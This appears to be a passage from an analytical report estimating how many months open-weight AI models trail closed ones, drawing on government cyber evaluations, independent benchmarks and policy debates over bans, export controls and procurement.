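Suppose every missing score is within 20 percentage points, or twice the typical noise, of its expected value. For a model with 24% coverage, the average over all the tests could then be wrong by up to 15 percentage points. Near the midpoint, that equals 2.9 index points on steep tests like ARC-AGI and 7.6 on shallow ones like WeirdML. If the closed model has the same coverage and the errors point in opposite directions, the possible error in the gap is twice as large. An estimated gap of 8 index points would become a range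 of about 2 to 14 on steep tests and about −7 to 23 on shallow ones.

Those limits are very cautious, since they allow every missing score of both models to be off by the full 20 points at once. But they hold no matter why each cell is empty, as long as the 20-point limit is right.

Knowing the direction of the bias can help more than narrowing the limit. If closed models have been fully tested and the analyst assumes that missing scores for open-weight models are no better than expected, the range for shallow tests becomes 8 to about 16 points, and the estimate of 8 is a minimum. That minimum no longer holds if closed developers may also have withheld bad scores, because including those scores would lower their models' ratings and shrink the gap.

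Each test that an evaluator runs and publishes regardless of the result removes one missing score from the calculation. Running half the missing tests would halve the width of the range, whatever the scores were. Starting with the leading open-weight model and the closed models nearest to it would take the fewest tests, since the size of the gap depends mostly on their scores.

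## What tests show when one evaluator runs every model

When one evaluator runs every model on the same tasks, no scores are missing, so a statistical model isn't needed to fill them in. Such tests cover far fewer models and subjects than Epoch's index, but their results don't depend on what developers chose to publish. This makes them a useful check on both small and large estimates of the gap. Most of the tests that give a lag in months come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the American testing centre.

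### Cyber tasks at the UK's AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading closed models. AISI picked these two open-weight models because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable one at its release. The first part of the test used 70 narrow tasks. A technically minded novice could do the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

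GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, which puts it four months behind. The result was the same at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones, so the token limit doesn't explain the result.

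The second part used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to work through a long series of steps on its own. One network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the closed frontier in this field.

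AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4 Pro must have lagged by more than 7 months on the long tasks. If AISI had tested only DeepSeek, the range would have run from 5 months to more than 7.

The shorter lag does not show that the difference in ability shrank, because closed models improved quickly in this period. The figure of 4 to 7 months also excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April whose jumps in cyber ability were among the largest AISI had seen. Neither open-weight model had matched them. However, AISI did not tune its setup for open-weight models and thinks its results probably underestimate their ability slightly.

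### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, a set it had committed to in advance. It found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own published results, the model performed as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's scores show how the choice of tests can produce such a difference. The last column gives Opus 4.6's lead in points.

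| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles | 63% | 46% | 17 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity | 46% | 32% | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 91% | 90% | 1 |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 95% | 96% | −1 |
| FrontierScience, science | 72% | 74% | −2 |
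| SMT 2025, mathematics | 94% | 96% | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 92% | 97% | −5 |

Across all nine tests, Opus leads by an average of 4.8 points. DeepSeek's report left out the first three, and on the other six DeepSeek leads by 0.7 points. These real scores show the same pattern as the earlier two-test example. The omissions don't necessarily mean DeepSeek hid anything, since CAISI keeps PortBench private and DeepSeek could not have reported a score on it.

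To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch's. It fits the same kind of curve to individual tasks instead of benchmark averages, with the same slope for every task. CAISI fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, weighted each field equally, and scaled the results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus about 28. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that if DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time.

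CAISI then looked for the American model with a similar rating and counted the months between the two releases. It also drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models and found that the American line was usually about eight months ahead. Because the lines group models by country, a strong American open-weight model would not shorten the gap between them.

Even in this table of four models and nine benchmarks, CAISI fully measured only 34 of the 36 scores. A technical problem left GPT-5.4 mini without a score on ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's 32% in cybersecurity is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. That is much safer than predicting a score from other benchmarks, because it uses the model's results on part of the same test. Cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total and had only this one benchmark, so a 5-point error in the estimate would move the weighted average by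 one point.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in July. CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The cybersecurity result agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, although CAISI used different tasks.

The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six is weaker evidence of catching up than it looks, because the tests had changed. CAISI lists 15 benchmarks used for the new overall rating, and they don't include ARC-AGI-2, the test on which DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by the widest margin.

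GLM-5.2's results were as uneven as DeepSeek's. It averaged 97.3% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 96.7% of Claude Opus 4.8, a newer closed model. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM, had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

Kimi K3 was tested much less extensively because the way it was hosted limited UK AISI and CAISI to a few cyber tests. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the model's weights were released.

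| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| 32-step network, average steps completed | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes did not report a lag in months. Kimi's overall cyber rating was based only on ExploitBench, so it had a wider margin of error than any other model's. A new leading open-weight model can therefore be missing most benchmark scores even when a government evaluator runs the tests and no one withholds results.

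### Unusual machine-learning tasks

WeirdML, the private benchmark behind the earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, shows the longest lag of any complete test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes how the WeirdML team ran all the major models it could still find, back to GPT-4, in the summer of 2025. The results table includes only models that completed all 19 tasks. The team usually ran a model five times on each task, took the best of five successive attempts in each run, and averaged the results.

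Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after the release of GPT-4's June 2023 version, the oldest one usable. The gap is three months longer if counted from GPT-4's launch. No open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models by the time of the post, 11 months after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 all fell short.

Eleven months is a minimum, because no open model had yet matched o1-preview in these tests. On several public benchmarks, R1 had matched it after 4.3 months, so the choice of tests changed the estimated lag by more than six months. The team called its conclusions tentative because they depend on very few releases. *How far behind are open models?* also acknowledges that outside hosts may have lowered some open-weight scores.

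### New biomedical studies

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) found a large gap in a very different field, biomedical research. Its 25 tasks come from studies first published between July and September 2026, after the stated knowledge cutoffs of all the models. A model gets the research question but no data, so it has to find and download the right public dataset, analyse it and report an estimate. It passes if the estimate falls within the published study's 95% confidence interval. For studies that report only an association, it passes if it finds the same direction and significance.

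Every model did each task three times in the same environment, with a limit of 300 turns and 90 minutes. The team also ran every task without data or tools, to see how much the models could guess. Failed and timed-out runs counted as wrong, so the table has no empty cells.

| Model | Without data | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 40.0% | 94.7% |
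| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 24.0% | 74.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open-weight) | 24.0% | 56.0% |

With data and tools, the closed models averaged 89% and the open-weight models 70%, a gap of 19 points. Without them, the averages were 40% and 26%, a gap of 14 points.

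The 19-point gap depends on which models are in each group. Leaving out Qwen3.8 27B, a small model, would cut the gap to about 15 points. The best closed models beat the best open-weight one by 13 points, or a little over three tasks out of 25, and some of that difference could be chance. The test did not include Kimi K3. Even when every tested model has a complete set of scores, omitting a model affects the estimate of the open frontier in the same way as it does in an index.

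The way Li and colleagues chose their tasks may have helped the open-weight models slightly. They filtered out findings that GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could predict from the question alone, which probably removed some that other OpenAI models would have guessed too. The test also can't show how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because it includes no older closed models to compare with GLM-5.3.

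### GLM-5.3 from its launch to October

GLM-5.3 had looked much closer to the best closed models when Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Z.ai had trained it on practice cyber tasks and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

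The CyberGym result is one of three cyber results in Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's own page.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by 0.7 points, but its score comes from a single run with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the lead could easily be luck. All eight models on the page scored between 77% and 85% on this test, so it separates them poorly. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 was far behind both closed models.

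Z.ai's table labels Fable 5 "w/ fallback", which presumably means that another model answered when Fable's outer safeguards blocked a request. If so, the table compares GLM-5.3 with what an ordinary customer would get, and Fable's own ability may be higher than the table shows. CAISI and AISI ran the American models with such safeguards switched off.

The page's table is also fuller than most, with 113 of 128 cells filled, but that doesn't mean one evaluator ran every model. For example, Z.ai lists the ExploitGym settings it used for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but none for the closed models.

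Outside tests soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually strong for an open-weight model. In October, the security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 long simulated scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

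Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, its closed model from April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both as having strong abilities of the same kind, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summed up the result as nearly level. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that GLM-5.3's safeguards were too weak, so it had some reason to stress the model's capability. But the published scores fit its comparison. Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two used different harnesses. A model that matched Mythos Preview in August would be four to five months behind.

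Epoch published a larger figure on 16 October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, the Cyber ECI, but only matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The two results may not conflict. In its newsletter a week later, Epoch AI compared "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. If Epoch was counting back from October, those closed models date from late March or April, when Mythos Preview came out. Epoch and Anthropic would then have matched GLM-5.3 with closed models of about the same date, and the lag would have grown by two months because GLM-5.3 was two months older. If Epoch was counting from GLM-5.3's release, the closed models date from January or February, and the two results do disagree.

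Epoch's summaries don't include a coverage figure for the Cyber ECI, so they don't show whether its table of scores was complete. Its estimated gap of 6 to 7 months agrees with the results of the complete tests, but it should be counted as another index estimate rather than as a complete test.

### One setup for every model

When one evaluator runs every model, no scores are missing, but the results depend on that evaluator's setup. CAISI avoided the hosting faults described earlier by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and running them on its own servers, while AISI used outside hosts. CAISI then checked its installation by reproducing the developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond.

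Both of CAISI's assessments ran agent tasks in one simple harness, the standard agent in the testing software Inspect, which may suit some models better than others. Changing only the prompt can also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and its scores were 5–10% lower without it. With those lower scores, GLM-5.2 would have been clearly behind Opus 4.8 in mathematics instead of narrowly ahead.

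Different evaluators also get different scores for the same model. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to prompts, harness and token budgets. On ExploitBench, however, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 was similar in two sources. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment, 24% in the joint test two weeks later and 24.4% in Z.ai's table. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% in CAISI's assessment and 40.0% in Z.ai's table. The gap was therefore 16.7 points in CAISI's assessment and 15.6 in Z.ai's table. It changed less than either model's score because both scores were higher in Z.ai's table.

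### The lags side by side

The lags in the table run from the release of a closed model to the release of the open-weight model that matched it.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, long cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, long cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
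| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, all fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| WeirdML, 2025 | None had caught up | More than 11 months |

Together, these results fit the larger estimates better than the smaller ones. The only lags as short as four months come from cybersecurity tests of the strongest open-weight model at the time. Those lags were also measured at release. If a model stays at the open frontier for 90 days, as assumed earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lags in CAISI's two general results would average about seven and a half and nine and a half months over that period. The WeirdML team's range for private benchmarks was 8 to 10 months.

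Counting from release dates may also favour open-weight models. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months.

The evidence is still limited. Both results on general capability come from the same agency and share most of their benchmarks. Nearly all the other results are about cybersecurity, which governments test because they worry about it. Nobody seems to have tested every model in law, medicine or office work and published how far the open models lag behind the closed ones.

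Epoch AI's estimate of four months differs from CAISI's eight partly because they measure the lag differently. Epoch rated Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of April 2026, slightly above GPT-5, and CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same month, level with GPT-5. Those ratings are fairly close, so much of the difference between the estimates comes from Epoch's 5% rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

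## How policy arguments use the gap

Whether the lag is four months or eight matters a great deal in some policy arguments and hardly at all in others. Security agencies treat the lag as time to prepare for attacks. In Washington, both sides of a 2026 debate over banning Chinese open-weight models pointed to how good those models had become. Supporters of export controls want to know how far China is behind the United States, and the open-closed gap often serves as a proxy. Companies and public bodies want to know whether open models are good enough to buy. Each argument can be tested at lags of four, six and ten months, which cover most of the estimates so far.

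### Time to prepare for attacks

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI therefore describes the lag as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months and concludes that this is short.

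Open-weight models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its 32-step simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, but the headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) doesn't mention cyber. The article mentions cyber capabilities in its first sentence, then gives 4 to 7 months as the lag of the most capable open models.

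Others expected a longer wait. In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, predicted 8 to 12 months, while the technology writer Ramez Naam predicted four months. SC Media UK reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In April, Lambert had called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

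| Estimate | Length | If counted from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Mollick | 8 to 12 months | December 2026 to April 2027 |
| Lambert | 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |

These estimates differ in what they measure. Lambert counts from when a capability exists inside a closed lab, which may be months before release. Anthropic's estimate includes companies that may never publish their weights. Naam's four months equals Epoch AI's average for general capability, and Mollick's range overlaps with the WeirdML team's 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, but neither of those averages measures cyber ability alone.

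### A capability first seen in April 2026

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability in April 2026, and a company that supplies software to hospitals needs six months to find and fix the flaws the model can exploit. The company can start only when it gets access to a model with that ability.

| Lag | Weights become available | Company with access from April | Company with access from June |
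|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 4 months |
| 6 months | October 2026 | Finishes just in time | Exposed for 2 months |
| 10 months | February 2027 | 4 months to spare | 2 months to spare |

The company should start fixing flaws as soon as it can at any of these lags, but the lag affects whether it can fix them all in time. At four months it cannot, so it should begin with the most dangerous flaws and plan other protections for the rest.

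In some fields, even a ten-month gap would be too short to prepare defences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years at best. If he is right, the conclusion about biology is much the same whether the gap is four months or ten.

A similar case did begin on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave selected partners access. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level. Its weights were due at the end of August, so on his view the wait for an equivalent open-weight model was slightly under five months.

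Public confirmation took longer. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding on 30 September, about a month after the planned release of the weights, which would have been too late for anyone waiting for that finding before acting.

Governments can publish test results quickly, but they don't always do so. CAISI and AISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 one week after its launch. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI also tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. If open models lag closed ones by four months, a publication delay like R1's could use up most of the preparation time.

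The date a capability becomes open does not determine how much damage follows. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. A surge of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month made him nervous about this claim, though he largely stood by it. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visiting Firefox user's computer. Finding the exploit is only one step, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

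Defenders also use open-weight models, so a long lag can hurt them. The Atlantic Council describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, investigated an attack on its systems in 2026. Hosted models had blocked the work, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

### Why a published average does not give the date

The preparation-time argument depends on how long it will take for a particular capability to go from first appearing in a closed model to being available in a model anyone can download. Most published figures are backward-looking averages over many capabilities. AISI's figure covers only cybersecurity, but it is also backward-looking, since it gives the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched. AISI says this does not predict when open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

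The simplest forecast of when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview adds AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April, which gives August to November 2026. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the closed trend, they would have needed about seven more months to match it, or 11 to 14 months in total. That moves the forecast to March to June 2027.

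If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, the simple forecast was much closer. It worked because Z.ai also made a jump, more than doubling GLM's score on ExploitBench between June and August. One success is little reason to trust the method after the next jump. The size of the gap is also less certain than Lambert suggests, because Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

The wait can differ even between two kinds of hacking. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. But on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. An organisation with a small, poorly defended network therefore had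 reason to worry as soon as Kimi's weights came out, while a browser developer had more time.

### The debate over a ban

The US government had considered restricting open weights before Chinese models led the field. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI later rated level with the best closed model. The agency advised against restrictions when the gap was unusually small, although it is unlikely to have had much evidence of this at the time.

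The later debate was about Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered several indirect bans in 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off access for Americans who didn't have a licence. Another plan would have required American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and pay for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these plans.

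Kimi K3 revived calls for a ban in July 2026. Axios described it as "just about as good" as American technology but didn't give a lag in months. Supporters and opponents of a ban could both cite this closeness. Opponents pointed out that American companies would lose cheap models that worked nearly as well as closed ones. The Atlantic Council cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding startup founders used open-weight models in their products. Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues against prohibiting open weights but doesn't estimate the gap.

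People worried about misuse saw the same narrow gap as a reason to act urgently. OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). An article at Tech Policy Press argues that government safety reviews should cover open models, even though users can sometimes remove a model's safety controls within minutes. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, replied that closed developers would benefit from rules that hurt their competitors.

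At the closed frontier's earlier pace of 1.3 index points a month, lags of four, six and ten months equal gaps of about 5, 8 and 13 points. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored roughly 8 points higher than GPT-5. Calling open-weight models nearly level with closed ones is therefore a stretch if the lag is six months, and wrong if it is ten.

But the main arguments on each side do not depend on open models being nearly level with closed ones. Amodei wrote in a July statement for Anthropic that he opposed a ban because a rule for legitimate American businesses would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among them. Just Security adds that no ban can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Both points hold whether open models are four, six or ten months behind. On the other side, the case for testing an open model depends on what that model can do, since a model ten months behind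 can still be dangerous.

The gap between Chinese and American open-weight models is a better guide to how far a ban would set a company back. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, an American company that needed open weights and had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would lose 84 days of progress. It would still lose 84 days if both models were another six months behind the closed frontier. A company that could switch to a closed model would gain capability but probably pay more.

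The same figures weaken the case for banning American developers from releasing model weights. As long as the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, such a ban would do little to delay when people can download a model with a new capability.

The administration backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. In August, the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models that exempted lower-cost open ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

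Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That account omits the separate negotiations over Chinese models that Axios describes in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

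### Open models as a measure of China

Supporters of tighter export controls treat the gap as a lead to protect. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. It wants to extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, limiting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and preventing them from training on American models' outputs without permission. With such a lead, Anthropic says, China would not match models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

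The low end of Anthropic's target is a 12-month lead. A current lead of four months would be eight months short of that, a lead of six months would be six short, and a lead of ten months would be two short. Anthropic's conclusion that the United States should do more holds in all three cases, but the required change is much smaller if the lead is already ten months.

A short lag does not show whether export controls work. Anthropic blames the small lead on loopholes, and expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An article at Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases help spread innovation globally. Both explanations fit a four-month lag. To choose between them, an analyst would need to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, and how much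 of their computing power came through the loopholes.

The open-closed gap equals the gap between China and the United States only when the best open-weight model is Chinese, the best Chinese model is open-weight, and the best closed model is American. In July 2024, the leading open-weight model was Meta's, so the near-zero open-closed gap did not measure China's position. In late October 2026, the best open-weight models were 26 points behind the leading American model on Artificial Analysis' index, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, was only 12 points behind. Using the open-closed gap to measure China's position would have more than doubled the estimated American lead.

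Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are moving towards keeping their best models closed, which would make this error more common. In his July statement, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring China "within a few months" of the American frontier. Whether Chinese models had open weights didn't matter to his main concern, he argued, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the army. Public benchmarks would not include that model.

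CAISI avoids part of the problem by drawing trend lines by country. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, it also distinguished China's domestic frontier from the global open-weight frontier. An analyst who wants to estimate the U.S. lead over China should base the Chinese trend line on all known Chinese models, including closed ones, and exclude American open-weight models from it.

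### Good enough to buy

Mozilla argues that open models have "caught up on capability and price". It cites a three-point gap on Artificial Analysis' index, with the best open model costing 60% as much as the closed leader. It also cites two estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, its own of about 4.4 months and Epoch AI's of four. It advises that either kind of model can handle tasks of up to eight hours, and that neither can handle tasks of more than twelve.

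Some of Mozilla's examples do not depend on the lag. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Both wanted control that a rented model could not provide.

For other services, the lag matters only if the work is close to the limit of what open-weight models can do. Mozilla gives the leading closed model a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which puts the limit for an open model L months behind at a horizon of 12 / 2^(L/5.5) hours.

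| Lag | Open-weight horizon | Two-hour task | Six-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.2 hours | Within it | Within it |
| 6 months | 5.6 hours | Within it | Beyond it |
| 10 months | 3.4 hours | Within it | Beyond it |

For a public office that needs help with two-hour tasks, the answer is the same at every lag, but for one with six-hour tasks, it depends on the lag. Mozilla's own 4.4-month lag gives a horizon of 6.9 hours, so its eight-hour rule is slightly generous. An office processing benefit claims would also need a success rate far above 50%, which would limit both open and closed models to shorter tasks.

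A buyer also needs results for its own kind of work. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. An archive that searches very long files would notice that difference even if the general lag were only four months. On expert office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

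Developers often face bigger obstacles than model capability. In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 17% named poor model performance as a challenge, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a difference Mozilla attributes to the tools used to run open models. The companies that signed Nvidia's letter also argue for choosing the right model for each job and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. That advice makes sense whether open models trail by four months or ten, though fewer jobs would suit them at ten.

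### Shortest and longest plausible lags

Someone defending against attacks should use the shortest lag in the range, while someone claiming that open models have caught up should use the longest. If lags of four, six and ten months are equally likely, the average is 6.7 months, but a company that finished its security work then would be too late in two of the three cases. If it finished within four months, it would be in time in all three, though it would have rushed some work unnecessarily.

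A claim of parity needs evidence against a long lag. If the data are consistent with a lag of either four or ten months, the four-month figure does not show that open models have nearly caught up. Epoch AI's 5% rule makes the longer lags easy to miss because it gives an estimate near the short end of the range. In the earlier illustration, reversing the rule doubled the lag from about four months to eight. A government could reasonably plan its cyber defences around a four-month lag and still require evidence against an eight-month lag before calling open models equal. Epoch's four-month estimate is least suited to supporting the claim that open models have caught up, which is how Mozilla uses it.

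Missing scores can widen the range of plausible lags at both ends. Defenders should allow for a strong open-weight model that nobody has tested yet, which would lower the minimum plausible lag. Someone claiming parity would have to rule out the effects of missing private scores and unreleased closed models, which could raise the maximum.
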